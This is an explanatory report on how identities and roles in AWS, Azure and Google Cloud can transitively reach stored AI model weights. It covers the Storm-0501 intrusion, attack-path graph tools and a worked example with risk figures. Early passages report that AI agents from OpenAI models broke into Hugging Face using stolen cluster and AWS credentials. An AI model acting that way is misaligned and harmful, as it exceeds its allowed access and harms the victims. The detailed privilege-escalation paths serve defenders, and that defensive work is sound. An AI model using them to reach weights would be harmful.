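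The volume of activity made the important steps harder to pick out. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, but Delinea counts only 271 in the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems. Defenders may do better to look for credentials used from unexpected places than to judge each action. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, offers alerts for a long-lived AWS key used from a new address and for temporary credentials used from several addresses. At Hugging Face, the agents used the server's AWS credentials from two outside hosting providers, which such alerts are meant to catch.

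### Replacing credentials and reducing their reach

Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. Delinea argues this was reasonable because long-lived, shared credentials make it hard to prove what an intruder did not reach.

Replacing a credential locks out someone who stole the old one, but the new one can have the same reach. Hugging Face also made changes that reduce reach. It blocked programs in its clusters from obtaining their server's AWS role and tightened the rules on which programs a cluster will run. It moved more programs to workload identity, which gives each program its own short-lived credentials in place of a stored key. It also shut down the connector and began rebuilding it. If the new version has a separate credential for each cluster, with only the permissions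 needed there, someone who steals one will no longer be able to access the other clusters with it.

The signing key needed more care than an ordinary password because its holder could create new tokens at will. According to trackr.live, services often keep a copy of the list of keys they trust, so they may accept tokens signed with a stolen key until they refresh that copy. The site recommends keeping signing keys in hardware or a service that never releases them. An intruder who controls a program allowed to request signatures can still do so, so the signing service should also check what each token would allow.

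Encrypting the stored secrets didn't help, because the cluster decrypts them for anyone with permission to read them. Encrypting weights wouldn't help either if the intruder's role is also allowed to use the decryption key.

Tailscale, whose product provided the private network, found no vulnerability in its software but concluded that it should have been able to prevent the misuse. One remedy it suggests is a proxy, which it sells, that adds the credential to each request so that programs never hold it. The idea is sound, but Hugging Face's connector was also an intermediary with access to many systems, and it became the most valuable thing to impersonate. The rule for tooling accounts would therefore also apply to a proxy in front of a weight account.

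The Commission's published repairs are more limited. It revoked the compromised account's rights and disabled the keys, but CERT-EU doesn't report that the Commission permanently reduced what such a key can do. CERT-EU's advice to other organizations includes SCPs that restrict sensitive actions. These would not help if the stolen key came from the management account, and CERT-EU doesn't say which account it came from.

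| | European Commission | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Potential reach | Other AWS accounts belonging to the Commission, to an extent CERT-EU doesn't specify | Every cluster that accepted the connector credential, with full administrator rights |
| Observed reach | One AWS account, with data relating to up to 71 clients and no known movement to other accounts | Most of those clusters, by Delinea's account of the timeline, or two connected clusters, by OpenAI's |
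| Time to detection | Five days until the first alerts | Signals during the attack, but no call to the on-call team; access ended after about two and a half days |
| Repair | Revoked the account's rights, secured the stolen key and disabled the new ones | Replaced all infrastructure credentials, shut down the connector, extended workload identity and blocked programs from obtaining server roles |

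## Organization-wide access in Azure and Google Cloud: the Storm-0501 case

An AWS organization passes limits such as SCPs down to its accounts, but not permissions, so a person or AWS itself has to create each path from one account to another. Azure and Google Cloud arrange their equivalents of accounts, called subscriptions and projects, in a tree, and a role granted at one level also applies to everything below it. A role granted at the top therefore covers every subscription or project, including ones created later. In August 2025, Microsoft described how a criminal group it calls Storm-0501 gave itself such a role in a large company's Azure environment, copied the company's data and then deleted many of the originals.

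### From the directory to every subscription

A company that uses Azure has a tenant, which is its own directory of users, groups and program identities in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Its servers and data are in subscriptions, which it can organize into management groups. Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?* explains that each directory has a single root management group above all the others. A role assigned at the root applies to every subscription in the tenant.

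Entra ID and Azure have separate roles. Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra ID, doesn't by itself let anyone read a file in an Azure subscription. But any Global Administrator can turn on a setting, described in Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups*, that makes them User Access Administrator at the root of the Azure resource hierarchy. Microsoft calls this elevating access. The new role lets them see all resources and assign roles in any subscription, so they can then give themselves a role that can read the data.

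Like AWS's default administrator role, the setting lets a company recover a subscription whose administrators have lost access. Microsoft also suggests using it to give an auditing or invoicing tool access to every subscription, in which case the rule for tooling accounts would apply to that tool.

A Global Administrator who hasn't elevated their access may not appear in a subscription's role assignments, so the owner of a subscription that holds model weights could check every assignment and still miss all the Global Administrators. A count of transitive reach has to include every Global Administrator and everyone who can take over one of their accounts.

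Elevated access can also last longer than the role that allowed it. Some companies use Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management to make people Global Administrators only for short periods. When the period ends, the elevated access stays on unless the person has turned it off. Someone approved for an hour could therefore still be able to assign roles in every subscription months later.

According to Microsoft's instructions, Azure records each elevation in a directory-level log, not the standard activity log, so a team that watches only the standard log would miss it. ADSecurity's *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited* notes that the Azure portal now lists the users who have elevated access. Elevation should be rare enough that a team can set an alert for every use.

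### How Storm-0501 became a Global Administrator

The victim, which Microsoft doesn't name, had several subsidiaries. Each ran its own Active Directory domain, a directory on the company's own servers that controls logins to its computers. The subsidiaries had separate Azure tenants, but their domains trusted one another. Synchronization servers copied users from the domains to the tenants.

Microsoft's report begins when the group already had administrator rights in one domain. The group took over a synchronization server and used the server's account to study the connected tenant, called tenant A here. It then tried to sign in as several privileged users. Microsoft believes the group had valid passwords, but multi-factor authentication and the tenant's other sign-in rules stopped every attempt.

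The group moved through the trusted domains to another synchronization server, which served tenant B. There it found a non-human Global Administrator account synchronized from the on-premises directory. It reset the account's password on premises, and normal synchronization copied the new password to the cloud.

Tenant B also required multi-factor authentication, but nobody had registered a phone or other method for this account, so Entra ID prompted for one at sign-in and the group registered its own. Another rule allowed the account into the Azure portal only from computers joined to both the domain and Entra ID, which delayed the group until it found such a server.

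| What the group controlled | What it gained next | Why it could |
|---|---|---|
| One subsidiary's domain | The synchronization server for tenant B | The subsidiaries' domains trusted one another |
| That server | A Global Administrator's password | The account came from the on-premises directory |
| The password | A successful sign-in | The account had no registered multi-factor method |
| Global Administrator | Power to assign roles in every subscription | Azure lets Global Administrators elevate their access |
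| Power to assign roles | The Owner role in every subscription | The group could assign roles to itself |

Separate tenants isolate resources better than separate subscriptions, because a Global Administrator has power only within their own tenant. Storm-0501 still got into tenant B because the subsidiaries had connected the directories that supplied the tenants' accounts. A company that puts its model weights in a separate tenant gains little protection if the administrators' accounts still come from a shared directory.

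### What the group took and destroyed

As Owner, the group could read the data and change the settings that protected it. It exposed storage accounts (Azure's containers for files) to the internet and copied their contents to its own servers. It then deleted storage accounts, disk copies and backups across several subscriptions, so that the company could not restore its data. Finally, it used a compromised user's Microsoft Teams account to demand a ransom. Microsoft doesn't say how much data the company lost.

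Some of the deletions were stopped by resource locks, which block changes to a resource until someone removes the lock, and immutability policies, which stop anyone from overwriting or deleting stored files. The group removed several of each and continued deleting. Where immutability policies remained, it encrypted the files with a new key and deleted the key. Deleting the key had limited effect because Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, and the customer can recover them during that time.

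Resource locks protect well against accidents but poorly against an intruder who has permission to remove them. Azure also lets customers lock an immutability policy so that nobody can delete it. This may be why some policies survived, though Microsoft doesn't give the reason. Neither resource locks nor immutability policies prevent copying, which is the main danger for model weights.

### The missing control

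The clearest gap was that the company had never registered a multi-factor method for tenant B's administrator account. Tenant B required multi-factor authentication, so an audit that checked only whether the policy was on would have passed it. In tenant A, a similar requirement stopped the same group from signing in, even though it had passwords for privileged users.

Microsoft also advises companies to create Global Administrator accounts in the cloud, with no connection to an on-premises directory. This would have blocked the attack path even earlier, because resetting a password on the company's own servers would not have affected the administrator's cloud account. It is probably the better long-term fix, because it keeps attackers who break into the on-premises network from reaching any of these accounts this way, whereas multi-factor authentication protects one account at a time.

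Microsoft emphasizes gaps in the victim's use of Defender, Microsoft's own security product. The group checked whether Defender was running on machines it entered, and the synchronization server it took over early didn't have it. Better monitoring might have exposed the intrusion sooner, but the victim could have blocked the route to Global Administrator without buying anything more. Microsoft has since reduced the permissions of synchronization accounts, which suggests that the synchronization software's defaults were also part of the problem.

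After signing in, Storm-0501 set up a tenant of its own as a trusted source of logins, which let it sign in as almost any user. Resetting the stolen password would therefore not have locked it out. The company would have had to remove that trust, the elevated access and the Owner roles separately.

An intruder doesn't need a Global Administrator account to do similar damage. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attackers who used compromised service principals, Azure's identities for programs, to explore Azure environments, delete resources and obtain credentials. The attackers deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted in an 18-hour intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026). A stolen service principal's reach depends on where in the tree its roles are assigned. If it belongs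 to a deployment tool with the Owner role on one subscription, the damage can stay within that subscription, but the same role on the root management group would give an intruder access to every subscription.

### Inheritance in Google Cloud

Google Cloud's resource hierarchy has an organization at the top, optional folders below it, and projects that contain the servers and data. Administrators can attach an allow policy, which lists who has which roles, at any of these levels. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* states that the effective policy for a resource is the union of its own policy and those it inherits. An allow policy on a single virtual machine therefore cannot remove a user's permission to administer all the virtual machines in a project.

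The own allow policy of a project that holds weights therefore lists only some of the people with access. An engineer with a storage role on the whole organization can read the weights without appearing in that policy. The project's owner may not be able to see the engineer's role, because viewing an inherited policy requires permission at the level it comes from.

The Organization Administrator role controls the top level of Google Cloud's resource hierarchy. According to Google Cloud, the role doesn't include permission to create folders or projects, but its holders can assign themselves other roles that do. A list of its permissions therefore greatly understates its power, as with the deployment role that UNC6426 used. An Organization Administrator can take control of any resource in the organization, but has no access to other organizations unless someone there grants it.

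### Super admins and the systems behind them

The super admins of the company's Google Workspace or Cloud Identity account, which holds its users and groups, rank above the Organization Administrators. The super admin who creates an organization automatically becomes its Organization Administrator. Any other super admin can take the role later, because all super admins can change the organization's allow policy. Google Cloud therefore tells customers to assume that super admins have full access to everything in the organization. Some super admins may be office IT staff who manage email and have never worked with the cloud systems.

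Google Cloud's *Super administrator account best practices* recommends keeping super admin accounts out of the Organization Administrators group, giving each super admin a separate login for that role, and protecting that login with a physical security key. It also recommends an alert whenever someone changes an allow policy. These steps make misuse less likely and easier to notice, but they don't reduce what a super admin can do.

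A company's identity provider and DNS can be just as important. Many companies let an outside identity provider, such as Okta or Entra ID, handle sign-in. Google can check that the provider signed a login, but not that it identified the right person. Organization Administrators sign in this way unless they are also super admins, who are exempt from single sign-on. Google also warns that someone who can add records to the company's DNS zone, which directs traffic for its domain name, might be able to reset a super admin's password. The domain's administrators might therefore be able to reach the weights, though few people would think to count them.

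A company could put its weights in a separate organization, which requires a separate Cloud Identity account. This isolates the weights from the main organization's administrators only if the new organization has its own users. If it admits users from the main Workspace account, a super admin there can impersonate them. Google generally prefers that companies have fewer super admins and divide their duties, because duplicate users are inconvenient and take more work to manage. The inconvenience may be acceptable for the few people who handle weights.

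### Impersonation and delegated chains

Google Cloud's closest equivalent of an AWS role is a service account, an identity meant for programs. Other principals can impersonate a service account by obtaining short-lived credentials for it, which requires a role on that account, usually Service Account Token Creator.

Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* gives an example with three service accounts. Account 1 has the Token Creator role on account 2, and account 2 has it on account 3. Account 1 can send one request that specifies account 2 as an intermediary and receive a credential for account 3. If account 3 can read the weights, account 1 can read them too, even though account 3's allow policy lists only account 2.

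The Token Creator role also allows account 1 to get credentials for account 2 directly, so account 1's transitive reach includes the permissions of all three accounts, as with the three roles in the AWS example. According to Google's guide, account 2 only passes the request on and gives account 1 no additional access, but this is true only of the delegated request.

| | AWS role chaining across accounts | Google Cloud delegated chain |
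|---|---|---|
| Requests needed | One for each role | One for the whole chain |
| What permits each link | The next role's trust policy and the caller's own permission | A Token Creator role on the next service account |
| Permissions of the final credential | Only the last role's | Only the last service account's |
| Longest life of an access credential | One hour | One hour by default, or 12 if an organization policy allows it |

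Inheritance makes Google's chains easier to create by accident than AWS's. Anyone granted Token Creator on a folder can impersonate every service account in every project under it. If a weight project later moves into that folder, its service accounts join the chain without any change to their own policies.

Google is stricter in that a service account generally can't use its short-lived credential to get a new one for itself. Google Cloud explains that an intruder could otherwise renew a stolen token indefinitely. The rule doesn't appear to cover two service accounts that can each impersonate the other, so reviewers should look for such pairs and remove one of the grants.

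### Policies that limit inherited access

Google Cloud has two kinds of policy that can override an inherited role. One is the deny policy, which blocks chosen permissions in a project, folder or organization, whatever roles a principal has, according to Google Cloud's *Deny policies*. A deny policy on the weight project could stop the engineer with the organization-wide storage role from using a permission there, if deny policies support that permission.

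The other kind is attached to the principals. According to Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies*, a company can use one to keep service accounts within certain projects, so it could confine its build pipeline's accounts to the build projects. These policies also cover only some permissions. If several apply to one principal, it can use the resources listed in any of them, so a broad policy can undo a narrow one. The last request in an impersonation chain comes from a different service account with its own boundary, so the company should check that its version of the policy can block the impersonation itself.

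Neither kind reliably restrains an Organization Administrator. Changing a deny policy requires the Deny Admin role, according to Google Cloud's *Deny access to resources*, but an Organization Administrator can grant themselves that role. SCPs in AWS have the same weakness.

Azure's nearest equivalent is the deny assignment, which blocks actions even if a role allows them. Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments* states that customers can't create one directly. They can get one by deploying resources as a deployment stack (a set that Azure manages together) with settings that deny changes. Sign-in rules such as those in tenant A can keep an intruder from becoming a Global Administrator, but they offer little protection afterwards, because a Global Administrator can change them.

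| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of isolation | Account | Subscription | Project |
| Root of trust | Management account | Entra tenant and any directory that supplies its administrators | Workspace or Cloud Identity account and the systems it relies on for sign-in |
| Form of chaining | One role assumes the next | One identity takes over another or assigns itself more roles | One service account impersonates the next, directly or through a delegated chain |
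| Default organization-wide administrator | Principals that the management account allows to use the default administrator role | None over subscriptions until a Global Administrator elevates their access | The super admin who creates the organization |
| Policies that can bind that administrator | SCPs and RCPs in member accounts, until the management account removes them | Sign-in rules, deny assignments and locked immutability policies | Deny policies and principal access boundaries, for supported permissions and until an administrator changes them |

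## Who can reach a dedicated weight account: a worked example

The owner of a weight account can list everyone the account's own policies allow in and still miss most of the people and programs that can reach the weights. In nearly every case so far, part of the path ran through something the owner doesn't control, such as a trust policy in a tooling account, a delegated administrator or a role at the top of an Azure hierarchy. Counting them all requires a map of the whole organization and a rule for tracing access through it.

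### How to draw the map

The map is a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows called edges. The nodes are the organization's principals and the resources worth reaching, such as storage buckets, encryption keys and servers. An edge from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can take over the second or, if the second stores files, read them.

An edge belongs in the graph only if AWS would allow the step, so every applicable policy must permit it. For a role assumption between two member accounts, the applicable policies are the caller's own policy, the role's trust policy, any permissions boundary on the caller, the SCPs on the caller's account and the RCPs on the role's account.

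SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a free tool for drawing such graphs, shows how easily a reader can misjudge whether an edge exists. In its example, a deployment role's policy lets it create small programs and run them under any role in the account, which by itself would make it nearly an administrator. But the role's permissions boundary omits the right to hand a role to a program, so AWS would refuse the request and there is no edge, even though no policy explicitly denies it. Adding that right to the boundary would create the edge.

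Once the edges are in place, the reviewer finds a principal's transitive reach the same way as for the chain of roles A, B and C. The reviewer follows edges from the principal and adds the nodes they lead to to a set, repeating until a round adds nothing new. This process always ends because the set can only grow and the organization has a finite number of nodes.

The owner of a weight account has one target and an unknown number of starting points, so the reviewer runs the same procedure backward. The reviewer starts with the weights and repeatedly adds every node that has an edge into the set. The final set includes a principal exactly when a forward run from that principal would reach the weights, so one backward run replaces a forward run for every identity in the organization.

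SpecterOps points out that each call to AWS's policy simulator checks only one action by one principal in one account, so no single result shows a chain of four steps through three accounts.

Some conditions in a trust policy, such as a required network address or multi-factor authentication, can't be checked until someone makes a request. AWSHound keeps any permission it can't disprove and ignores any denial it can't confirm, so it tends to draw too many edges. For a weight account, this is safer than drawing too few, because a missing path could lead to a theft, while a false one takes an analyst some time to check.

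### Edges that change permissions

A deployment role created a new administrator in the decisive step of the UNC6426 intrusion. A graph of role assumptions alone would not have shown that step, so the graph also needs edges for permissions that can be used to create other permissions.

In *TAC*, Hu, Khurshid and two colleagues (2026) searched more than 14,000 AWS operations for all those that can pass permissions from one identity to another. They sorted the results into 219 templates of five kinds.

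| Kind | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | Attach a policy to oneself | 15 |
| Permission delegation | Update a CloudFormation stack so that a program gets a stronger role | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | Add a user to a group | 6 |
| Code execution | Replace the code of a program that runs under another role | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Create an access key for another user | 7 |

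Each template covers one pair of identity types, such as group and user, so the counts measure variety and don't show that delegation accounts for most real attacks.

Edges of this sort complicate the calculation, because using one changes the graph. TAC, the detector that Hu and Khurshid built on these templates, deals with this in two alternating stages. In the first, it works out what everyone can do as things stand. If A(e) is the set of permissions that identity e holds, one round replaces it with

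A′(e) = A(e) ∪ A(d₁) ∪ A(d₂) ∪ …

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the identities whose permissions currently flow to e. TAC repeats the round until no set changes. In the second stage, the imagined intruder uses one of the permissions in their own set to open a flow that was closed, and the first stage runs again. TAC reports a problem if the target permission ever lands in the intruder's set.

The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One. An intruder controls a server whose role has one relevant permission, to assume a second role that can read stored files. The first stage gives the server only its role's permission. The intruder then uses that permission, which opens a flow from the second role, and the next run adds the right to read the files to the server's set.

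AWSHound combines permission to create a role, attach policies to it and assume it, the most common combination, into one edge that points at the account. How useful each permission is on its own depends on circumstances. For example, a new role with no policy is useless. AWSHound combines them because someone who holds all three can make themselves an administrator of the account without first finding a powerful role there.

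The graph has 156 kinds of edge, but the path search follows only the 36 that count as progress for an intruder. For example, the graph records that a role's trust policy names a principal, but the search ignores this unless the principal also has permission to assume the role.

Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) warn in *SkyEye* that some routes to higher privileges are open only to someone who holds several sets of credentials, and that tools which search for paths from one principal at a time will miss them. Their framework pools the information available through several credentials and follows chains of roles from there. They designed it for penetration testers, who seldom have permission to read a company's whole configuration. A defender who can already read everything doesn't need the pooling.

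The warning still applies to encrypted weights. Suppose one role can download the encrypted file and another can use the key, but neither can do both. A search from either role alone finds no way to read the weights, although an intruder who controlled both roles could read them. The reviewer can catch this by starting the forward calculation with both roles in the set and counting the weights as reached only when the roles in the set together have both permissions.

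### What the graph tools evaluate and omit

Kallio's *IAMGraph* describes a tool from the security company WithSecure that focuses on role assumption. It takes one file of identity data for each account and draws an edge for every trust policy. A second program, IAMSpy, then checks which of the trusted principals also have permission to assume the role, and IAMGraph draws a different kind of edge for those. Where a trust policy names a whole account, IAMSpy searches that account for every principal that could assume the role, including any the role's owner didn't consider.

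In Kallio's demonstration, a user in one account became an administrator in a production account through three role assumptions. IAMGraph can follow chains of any length and list roles that trust accounts outside the organization. But Kallio describes no check of SCPs, storage buckets or permissions that change other permissions. IAMGraph can therefore show a path that an SCP would block, and it cannot show one like UNC6426's. Kallio also concedes that someone still has to judge by hand which paths are dangerous.

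BloodHound, SpecterOps' program for mapping attack paths, covers far more. *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (SpecterOps, 2026) announced AWS support for the paid version in July. This version evaluates identity, resource and trust policies, permissions boundaries, SCPs and RCPs together, for ten services including storage, encryption keys, CloudFormation and Kubernetes clusters.

*Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026), written by SpecterOps' product chief, describes a hypothetical attack path. A build identity in a development account has no rights in production, but it can change a small program that runs under a stronger role. That role can assume a deployment role in another account, and the deployment role can reach production. Real intruders have used steps like these.

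The AWS support was still in beta at launch. SpecterOps writes that it keeps false alarms near zero but publishes no test of this. IAM Identity Center isn't among the ten services.

AWSHound followed three weeks later. It works with both the free and paid versions of BloodHound, and in one organization of more than 500 accounts it produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges in roughly 15 minutes of processing. SpecterOps is unusually frank about its gaps, several of which matter for weights:

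- It doesn't collect Identity Center's permission sets or assignments.
- It leaves out storage buckets unless the user turns them on, because they usually take the most work to collect.
- It draws no edge when a key's policy admits a principal from another account.
- It doesn't yet cover CodeBuild.
- It never looks inside a Kubernetes cluster, so it would miss a shared credential like the one at Hugging Face.

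AWSHound may have another gap that SpecterOps doesn't list. The company writes that assuming a role, even within one account, requires permission from both the role's trust policy and the caller's own policies. According to AWS, a trust policy that names a caller in the same account is enough by itself. If AWSHound works as described, it will miss edges that depend on the trust policy alone, including any inside the weight account.

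AWSHound's graph can also omit the weight account itself. To cover a whole organization, AWSHound enters each member account through a role that has the same name everywhere, and SpecterOps' example is the default administrator role. If an account doesn't have that role, AWSHound logs the failure and moves on. A company that has prudently deleted the default role from its weight account could therefore get a graph of every account except that one. AWSHound can also collect accounts one by one with separate credentials, so the company could add the missing account by creating a read-only role in it.

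The finished graph lists the best routes to the weights, so it needs the same protection as the database in AWS's audit tool, which is sensitive for the same reason.

### How TAC did against older detectors

Hu and Khurshid tested TAC on 533 configurations, each with a known way to gain a forbidden permission, and compared it with three established tools. Pacu and Cloudsplaining check for a fixed list of known attack methods, while PMapper draws a graph of users and roles.

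| Share of escalations missed | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic configurations | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 31 from a public training set | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 2 from real companies | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, both real configurations contained a path of five or more steps that all three older tools missed. This row is the least certain, since two cases can't establish a rate, but the owner of a weight account should worry about long chains like these.

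The rest of the table deserves some caution because a language model wrote the 500 synthetic configurations to the researchers' specification, though the researchers checked each by hand. Every configuration contained an escalation, so the test couldn't measure how often TAC raises a false alarm. Hu and Khurshid argue that it never does, because it reports a path only after confirming every step, and this holds if TAC's model of AWS's rules is right.

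Size is a bigger problem for large estates. The larger of the two real configurations had 251 identities, and TAC took up to 40 seconds on it. For companies with thousands of roles, the researchers suggest splitting the graph by account, but leave this to future work. This would cut the edges between accounts, so any implementation will have to carry them over from one piece to the next.

### An invented estate

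Suppose a company keeps the weights of its best model in a bucket in a weight account. The bucket's policy allows one reader from outside the account. The only other copies of the weights are in the memory of the company's training and serving machines. Seven principals outside the account have some connection to it.

| Principal | Account it belongs to | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | Serving | Read the weights, so that servers can run the model |
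| Deployer | Tooling | Manage permissions in the weight account and the serving account |
| Pipeline | Build | Assume the deployer |
| Management administrator | Management | Assume the default administrator role in the weight account |
| Delegate | Identity Center's delegated administrator account | Assign a person access to any member account |
| Trainer | Training | Write checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, to the weight account |
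| Scanner | Security | Read the weight account's settings |

A role in one AWS account can't directly edit permissions in another, so the deployer uses a helper role in each of the two accounts. The deployer and its helpers count as one principal.

This setup is ordinary. The company has followed RAND's advice to centralize its weights, and each permission has a sensible purpose. The company has to deploy software and run single sign-on, and AWS created the default role.

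### One reader or five

The loader is the only outside principal on the list with permission to read the bucket. Its own policy allows the read, and the bucket's policy names the loader.

The backward calculation starts from the same bucket and keeps going.

| Round | What the round adds | Why there is an edge | Outside principals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The loader, and administrator control of the weight account | Each can read the files | 1 |
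| 2 | The deployer, the management administrator and the delegate | Each can become an administrator of the weight account or give someone else that access | 4 |
| 3 | The pipeline | It can assume the deployer | 5 |
| 4 | Nothing | | 5 |

Only one of the five has permission to read the weights today, but the other four can get it in different ways. The management administrator assumes a role that is already in the account. The delegate creates a new assignment, which creates a role. The deployer edits policies, either to give a role in the weight account permission to read the bucket or, in the serving account, to change who may use the loader. If the company removed the deployer's rights in the weight account but not in the serving account, the second method would still work, and all five could still get access.

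A review limited to role assumptions would do better than the auditor. It would find the pipeline, the deployer and the management administrator, because all three enter the weight account by assuming a role. But it would miss the delegate, which has no role to assume there until it creates one.

The five principals can also represent more than five people. If 60 engineers can change what the pipeline runs without anyone else's approval, all 60 can reach the weights, which is three times the number RAND would allow to copy them. Everyone who can reset the management administrator's password can reach the weights too.

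### Why the trainer and the scanner don't count

The trainer can add files to the weight account but can't read any, even those it wrote. It also can't change policies or assume a role there. In the graph, the trainer has a write edge to the bucket but no edge to the stored weights. An intruder in the training account could overwrite good checkpoints but couldn't use the trainer to copy last year's model out of the bucket.

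This answer depends on which file formats the loader accepts from the trainer. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a program opens the file. If the loader accepts such a format, an intruder could plant a checkpoint that takes over the loader, and the trainer would become the sixth principal on the list. A permissions graph has no edge for this, so a reviewer has to ask about file formats separately. The invented company uses a format that holds only numbers.

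The list covers only access to the stored weights, so it leaves out the trainer. But the training machines hold the model they are working on in memory, and an intruder there can steal it without touching the weight account. Protecting the model during training requires a second count that starts from the training machines.

The backward calculation never includes the scanner, because the scanner holds no permission that leads to another identity. Like AWS's audit tool, the scanner could show an intruder where to go next. The intruder could learn from it that the deployer can change the bucket's policy, but couldn't use it to act as the deployer.

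That too could change with a small edit. If someone swapped the scanner's policy for ReadOnlyAccess, the scanner might be able to read the weights immediately. If someone left a password in a setting the scanner can see, the scanner could reach whatever the password opens. An annual review would miss either change for months, which is the best reason to redraw the graph whenever permissions change. Hu and Khurshid propose running TAC on every configuration change before it takes effect.

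### Which of the five the tools would find

Nobody has run these tools on the invented estate, but their documentation is detailed enough to predict most of the result.

| Principal | IAMGraph | AWSHound, with storage turned on |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | No, because it reads the bucket without assuming a role in the weight account | Yes |
| Deployer | Yes, as far as its helper role | Yes |
| Pipeline | Yes, as far as the deployer's helper role | Yes |
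| Management administrator | Yes, as far as the default role | Yes |
| Delegate | No | Probably not, because it doesn't collect Identity Center assignments |

IAMGraph would miss the loader, the only one of the five that the auditor found by reading the bucket's policy. AWSHound would probably find four of the five if it could collect data from the weight account. Both tools would miss the delegate, and SpecterOps doesn't list Identity Center support for the paid version of BloodHound either.

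The company would have to add the delegate by hand. An organization has only one delegate for Identity Center, and the management account can look up which it is, so this takes little work, though knowing to look is harder. The company would also have to add the people and systems behind the pipeline, such as the code-hosting service that triggers it, because AWS's data doesn't show who can change a repository hosted outside AWS.

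### Putting numbers on the difference

The following figures are invented to show how to compare the risk from five principals with the risk from one. Each is the chance that, within a year, an intruder breaks into a given principal directly rather than through another principal on the list. If indirect break-ins counted, the deployer's figure would have to be at least as high as the pipeline's, because anyone who controls the pipeline can assume the deployer role.

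| Principal | Chance of a direct break-in within a year | Chance that at least one principal so far falls |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | 1% | 1.0% |
| Deployer | 1% | 2.0% |
| Pipeline | 5% | 6.9% |
| Management administrator | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| Delegate | 1% | 8.3% |

If the five are independent, the chance that none of them falls is the product of their separate chances of surviving the year:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 0.917

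The chance that at least one falls is therefore about 8.3%. The auditor who found only the loader would have put it at 1%.

Most of the total comes from the pipeline, and its 5% chance is also the hardest figure to justify. If it were 10%, the total would rise to about 13.1%, whereas doubling the loader's chance would raise the total only to 9.2%. An unintended change by the build team could therefore affect the total more than a year of work by the weight account's owner to harden the loader.

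The calculation also assumes that every break-in ends in theft. An intruder might not notice where the pipeline leads, or the company might catch them first, so the chance of losing the weights would be somewhat lower than the chance of a break-in.

Independence is the weakest assumption. It means that a break-in at one principal doesn't change the chance of a break-in at another, but in a real company the same few people often run several principals. If one engineer uses the same laptop and login for the management account and Identity Center, an attacker who steals that login gets into both at once, so the two break-ins are a single event.

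If the five separate figures are right, shared logins can only lower the total or leave it close to where it was. The total can't fall below 5%, the pipeline's own figure, which it would equal if every break-in elsewhere happened together with one at the pipeline. It also can't rise above 8.5%, the sum of the five, which would require that no two break-ins ever happen in the same year.

In practice, though, shared logins tend to make the separate figures wrong. Someone who estimates each principal's risk from its own defenses will overlook a threat that comes from outside all five. Suppose a company-wide login system opens every principal on the list, and an intruder has a 2% chance of taking it over in a year. If the original figures omit this risk, the total is about 10.1%.

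The remedy is to model the login system as its own node, with edges to everything it gives access to and its own probability of being compromised. The laptop used to administer two accounts should be modeled the same way. This also makes the graph more useful, because a shared login is often an intruder's easiest route.

The eightfold gap between 1% and 8.3% depends on the invented figures. With any figures, though, the chance that somebody gets through is at least as high as the chance for the most exposed principal that can reach the weights, and a review of direct access may not list that principal.

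### What AI developers publish about isolating weights

AI developers have published a fair amount about who may use their weights, but much less about where the weights are stored and what can reach that location.

Amazon comes closest to describing accounts. Its safety framework for its most capable models states that all their development in AWS takes place in accounts that meet a required security standard, with identity and network boundaries and additional logging. To work with model data, engineers must belong to specially controlled permission groups and sign in with hardware tokens. AWS's key service protects the keys for stored checkpoints. The framework doesn't specify whether the weights have their own account, or which pipelines and administrators can enter it.

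The questionnaire for Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) asked more directly how the company limits access to unreleased weights. Amazon referred the reader back to its framework and gave no further detail.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls in more detail. Any employee who needs the weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time, and the access then expires. Anthropic also restricts where staff may store weights, divides its networks into segments and checks signatures in its build pipeline. Anthropic considered six routes to the weights, including privilege escalation, in which an intruder starts with limited access and expands it.

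The approval rule, as Anthropic describes it, applies to employees. In the invented estate, the loader and the pipeline are programs, so a rule for employees would not stop an intruder who had taken one over. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, whoever requests it. Because weights are very large files, a tight enough limit would give the company time to notice a theft through any of the five principals. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time. It has since reported that it plans to run its models for users in isolated environments and has started to put the necessary controls into production.

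OpenAI's published security measures increasingly address chained access. In 2024, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the company required several people to approve any grant of access to unreleased weights, and it restricted outgoing traffic and access to its build pipelines. It went further after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges in its research systems, and designed new network controls so that a break-in at one workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

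That is a goal about transitive reach, even if OpenAI doesn't use the term. It concerns the research environment in general and covers networks more clearly than roles. A company can separate two networks completely and still have a role in one that can read files in the other.

None of these documents discloses an account layout, so an outsider can't tell from them whether any of the three companies has a dedicated weight account or how many principals could reach it. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on RAND's highest security level, had to rely on her own estimate of the industry's security in a May 2025 talk. She thought most leading developers were finishing RAND's second level and moving into the third, and that some researchers still had weights on their own computers. Both may have changed since then.

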